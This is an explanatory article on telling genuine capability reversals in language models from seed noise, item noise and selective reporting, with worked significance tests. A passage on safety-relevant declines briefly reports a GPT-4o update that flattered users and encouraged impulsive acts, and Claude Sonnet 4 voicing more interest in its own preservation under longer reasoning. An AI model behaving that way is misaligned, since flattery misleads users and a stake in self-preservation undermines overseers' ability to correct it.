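# Telling real capability reversals from seed noise and selective reporting

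## What a capability reversal is and what can imitate one

Language models generally get better at a task as their developers make them larger, train them on more text, or let them reason for longer. A capability reversal occurs when performance on a task falls with a change that usually improves it, such as one of these. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent reversal between two sizes of Molmo 2, a family of models that take images as well as text. On BLINK, a set of 1,901 questions about visual perception, the model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answered 63.5% correctly, while the model with 8 billion answered 59.3% correctly.

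A larger model's score four points below a smaller one's is evidence that growth made it worse at this kind of task only if other models built by the same two recipes would show the same gap on other questions of the same kind. The two scores could also differ for other reasons. The larger model may have come from an unlucky training run, or its developers may have saved it at an unlucky moment. The 1,901 questions may happen to suit the smaller model. Someone may have picked BLINK from many tests only because the gap there was wide. The larger model may also be able to answer the questions, but not in the way the test required. Even a gap that holds up across models and questions may not come from size, because models released under one family name can also differ in their vision component, training data and later tuning, as Saxena and colleagues point out.

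### Axes and shapes

Researchers have claimed reversals along four axes. The most common is model size, counted in parameters. Two others are training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and training steps, the small updates by which a model learns. These mostly increase together because each step uses another batch of text. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) used twelve tasks already known for reversals to test the Pythia family of models at different points in training. On eight of the tasks, the largest model got worse with more training. The newest axis is reasoning length, the number of tokens a model writes before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant numbers to simple counting questions. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%.

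Inverse scaling is the usual name for a reversal along a scaling axis, most often model size. The term became common through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls with scale and then rises again. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) added a model of 540 billion parameters to the curves for the contest's eleven winning tasks. Performance turned back upward on six of them and kept falling on only four. A genuine decline between two sizes may therefore be a poor guide to performance at a third, and Molmo 2 offers only two points, which are too few to reveal a U.

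Emergence is a sudden improvement at some scale after little or no improvement at smaller ones. A lucky training run at one size can produce a jump as easily as an unlucky run can produce a dip, so a claim of emergence needs the same evidence as a claim of decline.

### From a score to a p-value

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Nobody cares about those particular questions for their own sake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and takes the score on the whole pool as the thing worth knowing. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the draw and the score on the pool. For a share p of correct answers on n independent questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so four times as many questions halve it. For the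 larger Molmo model that gives √(0.593 × 0.407/1901), or 1.13 percentage points; for the smaller one, 1.10. The standard error of the difference is √(1.13² + 1.10²), about 1.6 points. (Both models answered the same questions, and a calculation that uses this fact usually gives a smaller figure.)

The null hypothesis is that there is no true difference. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The BLINK gap of 4.2 points is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8 times in 1,000 (p = 0.008). Most researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but that probability also depends on how plausible a decline was to begin with.

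Chance in which questions were sampled is therefore a poor explanation for the BLINK gap. But the null hypothesis here is only that these two models would do equally well on the whole pool of questions. Testing it is enough for someone choosing which of the two to download, but not for someone claiming that larger models are worse at the task. That claim is about training recipes, and each model is only one product of its recipe.

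Every training run starts from random initial weights and reads its text in a random order. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, so changing only the seed produces a different model with a somewhat different score. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained and released such repeated runs, and they warn that conclusions from a single run can mislead. "Seed" can also mean an evaluation seed, which fixes only which answers one finished model generates. *Projected Distillation* (2026) puts the variation between training seeds at roughly fifty times the variation between evaluation seeds. A narrow error bar from asking one model the same questions repeatedly is therefore no evidence about what a second training run would have scored.

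A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, and developers often release the last one. Scores vary from one checkpoint to the next, even near the end of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points within the final 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters.

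### What an observed difference contains

These pieces fit into one line:

**observed difference = true difference + seed noise + checkpoint noise + item noise + selection bias**

The true difference is the gap that would remain if we trained each recipe with unlimited seeds, averaged over neighboring checkpoints in every run, and asked every question in the pool. Item noise is the error from asking only some of those questions. Each noise term is the difference between the larger model's random error and the smaller model's, and it averages to zero over many repetitions. Selection bias arises when someone chooses a comparison because of its result. It comes from the same noise but doesn't average to zero, because the choice favors errors in the direction of that result.

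Suppose that the standard deviation of BLINK scores (their typical distance from the average) is 2 points between seeds and 0.5 points between late checkpoints. These figures are invented. Both models have these two sources of noise, and the squares of independent errors add, so the standard error of the difference becomes √(2 × 2² + 2 × 0.5² + 1.6²), or about 3.3 points. The gap of 4.2 points is now only 1.3 standard errors. If there were no true difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five.

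| Evidence | Standard error of the difference | p-value for a gap of 4.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| One run per size, item noise only | 1.6 points | 0.008 |
| One run per size, all three noises | 3.3 points | 0.2 |
| One run per size, ten times the questions | 3.0 points | 0.16 |
| Ten runs per size, original questions | 1.8 points | 0.02 |

Seed, checkpoint and item noise all shrink with more data, but each needs a different kind. Training ten runs of each model size helps a good deal here, while testing on ten times as many questions barely helps because it leaves the seed noise unchanged. Averaging over checkpoints reduces checkpoint noise, but less than it would if neighboring checkpoints didn't resemble each other.

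A seed deviation of 2 points is plausible. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that reruns of one fine-tuning recipe (further training of an existing model) that changed only the seed varied roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a 1,000-question benchmark implies. It treats "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all" as the proper yardstick for a claimed effect. Large models trained from scratch may well vary less across seeds, but computing a p-value from item noise alone effectively assumes that seed noise is zero.

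With more questions, selection bias produces smaller false declines, but they look just as significant. Suppose two models do not truly differ on any of 100 tasks, the tasks vary independently, and each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. The chance that at least one task shows a fall of 4 points or more, which is two standard errors, is about 90%. Quadrupling the questions cuts the standard error to 1 point, so a spurious fall of 4 points becomes rare. But a fall of 2 points is now two standard errors, and the chance that at least one task shows a fall that large is still about 90%. When the selection is among training runs, extra runs can make the bias worse, because the worst of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 0.6 for the worst of two.

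It helps to check a reversal on data that played no part in selecting it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize ran the entries on private families of models to catch tasks that had overfitted to the quirks of one family. The Molmo gap has had no such check. Saxena and colleagues mention it as one of several clear exceptions in results for 19 models on nine test sets, so it appears in their text because it stood out. They acknowledge the same problem in their finer-grained results, where they call the p-values for cases picked from the same data exploratory.

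### When the score falls and the capability does not

A difference can survive all of this and still mislead. In July 2023, the *Fortune* article *Over just a few months …* (Confino, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's success rate on a simple math problem, deciding whether a number is prime, had fallen from 98% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the underlying test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They also tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and in most cases neither worked through the divisions. The fall was real, since sampling error could not explain a drop that large on 500 questions, but it reflected a change of guess between two versions that both lacked the skill.

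Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, what a model is able to do, from behavior, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They discuss successive releases of a product, which are not one of the four axes above, but scores can also differ from capability along any of those axes. Wei and colleagues found that adding a single worked example to the prompt made the scaling curves U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where scores had kept falling, which suggests that part of the decline came from how the larger models interpreted the question. The BLINK scores come from models told to give an option letter directly, so they don't show what the larger Molmo model might do with a different prompt.

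### Two mistakes and what they cost

Evaluators can report a decline that did not happen or dismiss a real one. Developers routinely choose training data and methods from small experiments, so a false alarm can lead them to drop a good recipe. It can also lead a customer to buy the weaker model, and researchers may spend months trying to explain something that never happened. Public false alarms also persist. The prime-number story seemed to confirm some users' existing suspicion that OpenAI was degrading GPT-4 to save money.

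Declines are often no bigger than the noise, so it is easy to miss real ones and to find false ones. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and internal tests did not reproduce the problem. Anthropic later traced the decline to three causes. One of them, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

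Where the behavior matters for safety, the second mistake can be much more harmful, even if the model's capability hasn't changed, because the behavior itself does the harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The offline tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. Longer reasoning can also bring unwelcome changes in behavior. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer.

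A developer can measure a decline and still dismiss it because it is not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor on difficult conversations in eight categories of disallowed content. Six of the eight safety scores fell, but OpenAI calls the two models comparable in every category except gore and sexual content, the only two where the fall was statistically significant. The score for hate fell from 0.904 to 0.827 and the score for extremism from 1.000 to 0.943, both larger drops than the significant one for sexual content, from 0.857 to 0.806. A larger drop can fail the test because significance also depends on the number of conversations and on how often the two models disagree. The card's table does not give the number of conversations. If it were 100 per category, then by the arithmetic used above for BLINK, a true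 fall from 90% to 85% would reach significance only about one time in five, so a non-significant result would not show that the two models are comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also sets aside a regression on hateful image prompts as "not statistically significant".

With a fixed amount of data, a stricter significance threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real declines. The usual threshold of 0.05 stays the same regardless of which mistake is worse. It may be too lenient for an odd dip on a perception benchmark, especially if someone searched hundreds of tasks to find it. It is probably too strict for a drop of nearly eight points in a score for hateful content, where a false alarm would only lead to another round of testing.

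## Stating the claim and choosing a test

A researcher has to choose the claim before choosing the test. "Performance on this task declines with scale" can mean that one released model does worse than a smaller one, that a training recipe produces worse models at larger sizes, or that size hurts performance on the task across many model families. The BLINK gap is fairly strong evidence about the two Molmo models, weak evidence about their recipe, and almost no evidence about large models in general.

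### Three claims and what to sample again

One way to tell these claims apart is to ask what a second team would have to replace to repeat the study. To check whether the larger Molmo model is worse than the smaller one at visual perception, they would keep both models and write new questions. The relevant uncertainty is item noise, which exists even if a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Rerunning the test might give exactly the same scores, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5. For the same reason, two training curves can stay apart at every checkpoint just because the questions happen to suit one of the models.

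*New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Some evaluators care only about benchmark accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST publication it summarizes, provides methods for both. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A claim that a model has become worse at a kind of task is about generalized accuracy.

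Testing a claim about a training recipe requires new training runs as well as new questions. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, which is the particular model tested, from the procedure that produced it. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an early and widely used language model, with different seeds. A recipe's performance is the accuracy its models would have on the whole pool of questions, averaged over all seeds, and a reversal means that this average is lower at the larger size. To estimate the uncertainty, Sellam and colleagues repeatedly resample both the seeds and the questions with replacement and recalculate the result each time. When an experimenter modifies existing models, comparing each modified copy with its own original cancels part of the seed noise. Models of two different sizes cannot start from the same weights,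 so a comparison between sizes usually includes the full seed noise of both.

For a claim about scale in general, the second team would also need families that the first team had not tested. Fifty comparisons within one family are evidence from only one family, and Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls the mistake of counting them as fifty pseudoreplication. He gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. If size had no effect, a family's largest model would score below its smallest about half the time, so the chance of every family declining would be 1 in 16 with four families (p = 0.06) and 1 in 32 with five (p = 0.03). These figures overstate the evidence, because developers share training text and copy each other's methods, so the families are not fully independent.

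| Claim | What to sample again | Smallest decline worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| These two released models differ | Questions | One that would change which model a user picks |
| This recipe gets worse when enlarged | Questions, and seeds at each size | One that would change a developer's plans for the next run |
| Scale has this effect across families | Questions, seeds and families | One that would change what people expect of an untested family |

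For a user, the threshold may be very low. A model with twice the parameters usually costs more to run, so even a tie is a reason to choose the smaller one. A developer has to consider whether the decline would recur in the next run. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points at each size, the larger model would score lower in about three out of four new pairs of runs when the true average decline is 2 points, and in about nine out of ten when it is 4 points. A developer who can afford only one large run may reasonably ignore the smaller decline. An average over families should be reported with its spread, since an average fall of 2 points could consist of 6-point falls in half the families and 2-point gains in the other half.

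This threshold is best fixed before seeing any scores. Krishnamachari recommends this for claims that two methods perform equally well, and also recommends basing the threshold on something substantive, such as a known level of noise. The same procedure works for declines, where the whole 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) must lie beyond the threshold. For the BLINK gap, the interval runs from about 1 to 7 points when only item noise is counted. That excludes zero, but someone who had set a 2-point threshold in advance could not claim a decline that large, even for these two particular models.

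### Two models on one test set

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a better test than comparing their overall scores. Let b be the number of questions that only the smaller model gets right, and c the number that only the larger one gets right. On n questions, the smaller model's lead is exactly (b − c)/n. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to this lead, so all the evidence about which model is better comes from the b + c discordant questions, where exactly one model is right.

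Suppose that the two models are equally good on the pool of questions. A discordant question is then as likely to favor one model as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With d = b + c such questions, the probability that exactly k of them favor the smaller model is C(d, k)/2ᵈ, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d. The one-sided p-value is the probability that at least b of them do:

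**p = [C(d, b) + C(d, b + 1) + … + C(d, d)] / 2ᵈ**

This is the exact version of a test from *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947). The table applies it to three comparisons in which the smaller model is ahead by five questions.

| Only smaller model right | Only larger model right | One-sided p | Two-sided p | Two-sided mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
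| 5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

At 5 against 0, only one of the 32 possible sequences of coin tosses favors the smaller model every time. At 9 against 4, 1,093 of the 8,192 possible sequences (715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) favor it at least nine times. At 20 against 15, a lead of five is ordinary. A chance lead is typically about √(b + c), so five questions are 2.2 standard errors in the first row of the table but only 0.8 in the last.

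The one-sided p-value is appropriate only if the researcher predicted a decline before looking at the results. Someone who noticed the decline first should double it, since a surprising gain would have attracted attention too. The doubled p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even for a result of 5 against 0.

The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Saxena and colleagues, who use one-sided exact McNemar tests, point out that a net advantage of five questions is a gap of 25 points on a test of 20 questions and 0.45 points on a test of 1,109. A split of 5 to 0 gives the same p-value in both cases. The gap in points and its confidence interval therefore belong beside the p-value.

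The exact test is conservative because only a few p-values are possible when there are few discordant questions. With four, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.0625. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false positive rates for several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its rate averaged 3.5% and peaked just under 5%, although it is not guaranteed to stay below 5% in other scenarios. The choice of version can decide a borderline case. For a split of 7 against 1, the two-sided p-value is 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p. Researchers should therefore choose a version before seeing the results.

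People can easily overestimate what a small test can detect. *PriorProof* (2026) compares an automatic measure of how novel a mathematical proof is with a language model's judgments on 76 test pairs. Only the language model was right on 15 pairs, and only the measure was right on 8. That gives the language model a lead of 9 percentage points, with an exact two-sided p-value of 0.21. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) calculates the smallest observed lead that reaches significance when exactly one of the two systems is right on a quarter of the questions. A test of 108 questions needs a lead of 9.4 points, one of 322 needs 5.5, and one of 1,985 needs 2.2. These figures are too low for planning a test, because true leads of exactly these sizes would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true leads would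 have to be about 13.5, 7.8 and 3.1 points.

Pairing helps because models tend to miss the same questions. The BLINK gap is about 80 questions out of 1,901. If the two Molmo models were right or wrong independently of each other, they would disagree on about 900 questions and the gap would be 2.7 standard errors, the same result we got by treating the scores as unrelated. If they disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, the gap would be 3.7 standard errors.

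Averaging several answers to each question can help further when a model's answers vary. For models that solve about half of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. (Averages are no longer just right or wrong, so this calculation uses the standard error of the per-question differences instead of McNemar's test.) Averaging removes only the randomness in the answers. In an example by Miller, in which questions are spread evenly from hopeless to trivial, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remainder is item noise, which only more questions will reduce. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how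 random its answers are, merely to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behavior and can turn randomness that averaging would have removed into differences between questions, which averaging can't remove.

McNemar's test doesn't account for seed noise, because it treats both models as fixed and considers only the chance in which questions were on the test. Two models of the same size and recipe that differ only in their seed might have true accuracies of 60% and 58%. On 10,000 questions, a quarter of them discordant, the expected gap is four standard errors. The tiny p-value would be correct, because the two models do differ, but the difference would come from the seed rather than size. With enough questions, almost any two models will differ significantly, so a small p-value for a large and a small model is no evidence about what another seed would produce.

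*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models on problems longer than those they had trained on, such as longer sums. The scaling curve could look smooth or show a sudden jump, depending on which seed the researchers held fixed across model sizes.

This limitation has long been known. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once. For those that can run ten times, he preferred a test that trains repeatedly on different halves of the data, partly because it directly measures variation due to the training set. Nadeau and Bengio complained that most significance tests in the machine learning literature ignored that variation. Researchers can usually train a large language model only once, which explains why McNemar's test is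 popular and why they so often use it to support claims about training recipes.

### Several sizes and one run of each

You can test the recipe without repeating any run if the family has four or five sizes. Suppose size makes no difference to performance on a task. The scores will still differ, because each depends on the model's seed, its checkpoint and the questions. If the sizes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores across sizes is equally likely, then each of the K! possible orders for K sizes has probability 1/K!. Only one of them falls at every step, so the probability of a perfect decline is 1/24 (0.042) for four sizes and 1/120 (0.008) for five.

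This is the simplest case of a permutation test. In general, the researcher chooses a measure of decline and calculates it for the observed scores and for every reordering of them. The p-value is the share of orders, including the observed one, that give a decline at least as strong as the observed decline.

With three sizes, even a perfect decline has a p-value of 1/6. On CountBench, a counting test, three sizes of the Qwen3-VL family scored 88.4, 84.9 and 80.5. The decline is nearly 8 points, but this test can't show it to be significant with only three sizes. Families with more sizes can still show a perfect decline by chance if you search many tasks. Among 200 tasks on which size makes no difference, five sizes will produce an average of about 1.7 perfect declines (200/120). If the tasks vary independently, the probability of at least one is 81%.

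The permutation test reflects run-to-run variation because each size comes from its own training run. A lucky run at the smallest size and an unlucky one at the largest would produce a false decline, and the K! orderings that the test counts include those in which this happens. We do not need to know the size of the seed noise because the shuffled scores already contain it. Adding questions makes each score more precise but cannot push the p-value below 1/K!. The number of training runs limits the evidence, which is appropriate because the claim is about a training recipe.

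That protection depends on exchangeability, which requires similar noise at every size as well as equal average performance. Suppose that scores at the largest of five sizes vary far more between seeds than scores at the other four. The largest model will then come last about half the time, and the probability of a perfect decline rises from 1/120 to about 1/48. The runs must also be independent, which is doubtful if a developer trained the smaller models on a larger one's answers. Some questions may also favor small models and others large ones. Even if the two kinds balance out in the pool, a test that happens to contain too many of the first kind will show a steady decline. A second set of questions protects against this, but shuffling the sizes does not.

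The test's main weakness is its low power, meaning it has a small chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose performance truly falls by 2 points at each step across four sizes, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The four scores will come out in perfect order only about 37% of the time. Any other order has a p-value of at least 0.17, so the test would miss this 6-point decline more often than not. More sizes or more runs per size would help, and the number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between seeds.

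Question-level tests can compare more than two models without reducing thousands of answers to four or five scores. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question and checks whether their average ranks differ, gave p = 0.0005, good evidence that the six models are not equally accurate. But like McNemar's test, it treats the trained models as fixed, so it doesn't account for seed noise. It also ignores the models' order. Applied to a family of different sizes, it could give the same p-value for a steady decline, a steady rise or one bad model in the middle.

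### Rank correlations, slopes and U shapes

Kendall's rank correlation is less strict than requiring a decline at every step. It is the number of pairs of sizes in which the larger model scores higher, minus the number in which it scores lower, divided by the total number of pairs. This value, called tau, is +1 for a perfect rise and −1 for a perfect decline. With five sizes, a perfect decline or one with a single pair of neighbors swapped accounts for 5 of the 120 possible orders, so a decline with one swap still gives p = 0.042 in the permutation test. With four sizes, only a perfect decline gives p below 0.05. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses Kendall's correlation across 14 models to test whether those that solve more problems also reject more flawed ones. Fourteen models have about 87 billion possible orders, so the p-value is estimated from a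 random sample of 200,000.

Unlike Kendall's correlation, a fitted slope accounts for the size of each change. The researcher fits a straight line to the scores, usually against the logarithm of model size, and reports the average change per step. Shuffling the scores gives a p-value for this slope too. The following scores are invented, with model sizes equally spaced on the logarithmic scale.

| Scores, smallest to largest model | Kendall's tau | Slope per step |
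|---|---|---|
| 60.0, 59.9, 59.8, 59.7, 59.6 | −1 | −0.1 points |
| 58, 60, 59, 61, 40 | 0 | −3.5 points |
| 60, 50, 40, 51, 61 | +0.2 | +0.3 points |

In the top row, Kendall's correlation is −1 (p = 0.008), although the whole decline is less than half a point. In the middle row, it is zero and misses a collapse at the largest size. The slope reflects the collapse, but its permutation p-value is 0.19, because one terrible run had a 1-in-5 chance of landing at the largest size. Only another run of the largest model could distinguish a failed run from a real collapse at that size.

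Both measures miss the U shape in the bottom row. Krishnamachari recommends plotting the residuals, the differences between the scores and the fitted line, because a U-shaped pattern in them means that a straight line was the wrong model. The usual next step is to add a squared term and test whether the fitted curve bends upward. Even if the bend is significant, the researcher still needs evidence that scores fall before the turning point and rise after it, because a decline that levels off also bends upward.

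Such evidence is hard to get from a few models. With five exchangeable sizes, 14 of the 120 possible orders fall steadily to a low point at one of the three middle sizes and then rise steadily, so a perfect U appears by chance about 12% of the time. If the researcher predicted that the low point would be at the third size, the chance is 6 in 120, or 5%. A test for a U will also miss a plain decline, because it requires performance to recover.

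All three methods can fail on real curves. On one set of engineering questions, eight sizes of the InternVL3.5 family, from smallest to largest, scored 27.6, 48.3, 44.8, 31.0, 51.7, 58.6, 62.1 and 27.6%. Kendall's tau is +0.32, a mild rise, even though the largest model did no better than the smallest. All eight percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 29, which suggests that the set had 29 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of 8 or 9 points, and much of the rise and fall could be item noise.

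### Small test sets and clustered questions

The error bars used so far assume that scores vary around the truth in a bell curve, which is a good approximation for thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on it for fewer than a few hundred. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, which implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%. The formula also understates uncertainty in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing questions from the same test, were also too narrow.

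For a single model they recommend the Wilson interval, which has a simple formula. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same. For two models tested on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. On small tests, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried missed the true difference too often. A Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing is simpler and a reasonable substitute, but it tends to be wider. Either Bayesian interval complements McNemar's test by giving a range for the size of the decline.

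Questions also often come in groups. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so the ten results are not independent evidence. Miller accounts for this with the clustered standard error, adapted from the social sciences. To compare two models, we take the difference in their scores on each question and subtract the average difference. We then add up the results within each group, square each group's total, and sum the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of questions. It is large when a model's advantage varies from passage to passage, because the group totals are then large.

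The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error for single models' scores was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. In simulations, Mandujano Reyes found average ratios between 1.4 and 2.1. The ratios were largest when groups were biggest and the questions within them were most alike.

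McNemar's test has the same weakness. A split of 5 against 0 gives p = 0.031 only if the five questions are independent. If all five concern one passage, they may amount to only one independent observation. One remedy is to treat each passage as a single unit. This means adding up the smaller model's lead within each passage, then checking how often randomly reversing the signs of these totals gives an overall lead at least as large as the one observed.

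Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave accurate intervals on small tests. Such models are easy to misspecify. When Mandujano Reyes first analyzed the six models on MMLU-Pro, he allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions. This lost the benefit of pairing, so the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points instead of 1.30. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and clustered comparisons and reads the output of common evaluation software.

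When another language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add further error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications because they left out this error. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because it narrows the interval around a score that the grader may have shifted. A researcher who suspects a reversal on such a test should have a second grader, with different instructions, mark both models' answers before treating the gap as real.

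## Measuring how much results vary between training seeds

To claim that a training recipe gets worse when scaled up, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary when only the seed changes. Researchers usually measure this by training the same model several times with different seeds. Few groups have done this with language models, and the standard deviations they report range from about 0.2 to 4.4 points, depending on the recipe and the benchmark. A one-point decline would be good evidence of a real reversal if the standard deviation were 0.2 points, but not if it were 4.4.

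### What a seed changes

In pretraining (training a model from scratch), a new seed can change the training sequences themselves, as well as the initial weights and the order of the text. In the PolyPythias runs, the software shuffled whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so each seed produced sequences that no other seed did. Fine-tuning also has randomness, in the order of its examples and the starting values of any weights it adds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which fine-tuned existing models to reason in Greek, varied only these two things between runs, so the spread in its results does not include pretraining noise.

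If a model answers with some randomness, its scores also vary between evaluations of the same trained copy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports evaluating each of nine reasoning models 20 times on math benchmarks. The standard deviation across evaluation seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points, and the variation was worst on two tests with only 30 and 40 questions. Someone who retrains a model and asks each copy 30 questions once may mostly measure this randomness. Averaging many answers to each question largely removes it and takes far less compute than another training run.

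A nested design separates pretraining noise from fine-tuning noise. The experimenter pretrains several models and fine-tunes each of them several times. Runs that start from the same pretrained model differ only by fine-tuning noise. The averages of these groups differ by pretraining noise plus whatever fine-tuning noise survives the averaging. With m fine-tuning runs per pretrained model:

**variance of group averages = pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance / m**

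Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes each of five pretrained models four times. The scores have a standard deviation of 2 points among runs from the same pretrained model, and the five models' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The variance due to pretraining is then 1.8² − 2²/4 = 2.24, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The experimenter could not have measured this variation with twenty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model. The average of those twenty runs would typically be 1.6 points from the recipe's true average, compared with 0.8 for the five-by-four design.

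Initial weights and data order need a different design because every pretraining run has both, so the experimenter varies one and holds the other fixed. At 160 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues released three models that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights, which is too few to compare the two spreads with confidence. Findings on other neural networks conflict. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, lists studies that found initial weights more important, one that found data order more important, and one in which changing a single bit of the initial weights produced as much disagreement between runs as changing everything. If language models behave like the last case, dividing the noise between the two sources is of little use, since changing either is enough to alter the course of training.

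### Why the same seed number does not pair two sizes

Pairing a small and a large model trained with the same seed, then analyzing the differences pair by pair as one does with questions, helps only if the two runs in a pair tend to score unusually high or low together. A seed only sets the starting point for a stream of random numbers. A larger model draws more of them and arranges them in layers of a different shape, so the same seed gives the two sizes unrelated initial weights. In PolyPythias, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 went badly wrong at 410 million parameters, but the runs with those seeds at the four smaller sizes were not outliers.

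In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model in the original family on the same text in the same order, so a difference in order can't explain a gap between sizes. But an order that happens to help one size may not help another. A researcher with several seeds could check this by correlating the two sizes' scores across runs that share an order.

Sellam and colleagues treat models with different architectures as unpaired and assume that their seed errors are uncorrelated. This makes the error bar too wide if a seed that is good for one model tends to be good for the other. It makes the error bar too narrow only if a seed that is good for one model tends to be bad for the other, which they see little reason to expect.

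### Two suites of repeated runs

A multi-seed suite is a released set of models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. One example is MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues released in 2021. They call their method of resampling seeds and questions together the Multi-Bootstrap. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference between the two models has the opposite sign from the observed difference. For an unpaired comparison, the method draws seeds separately for each model but uses the same questions for both.

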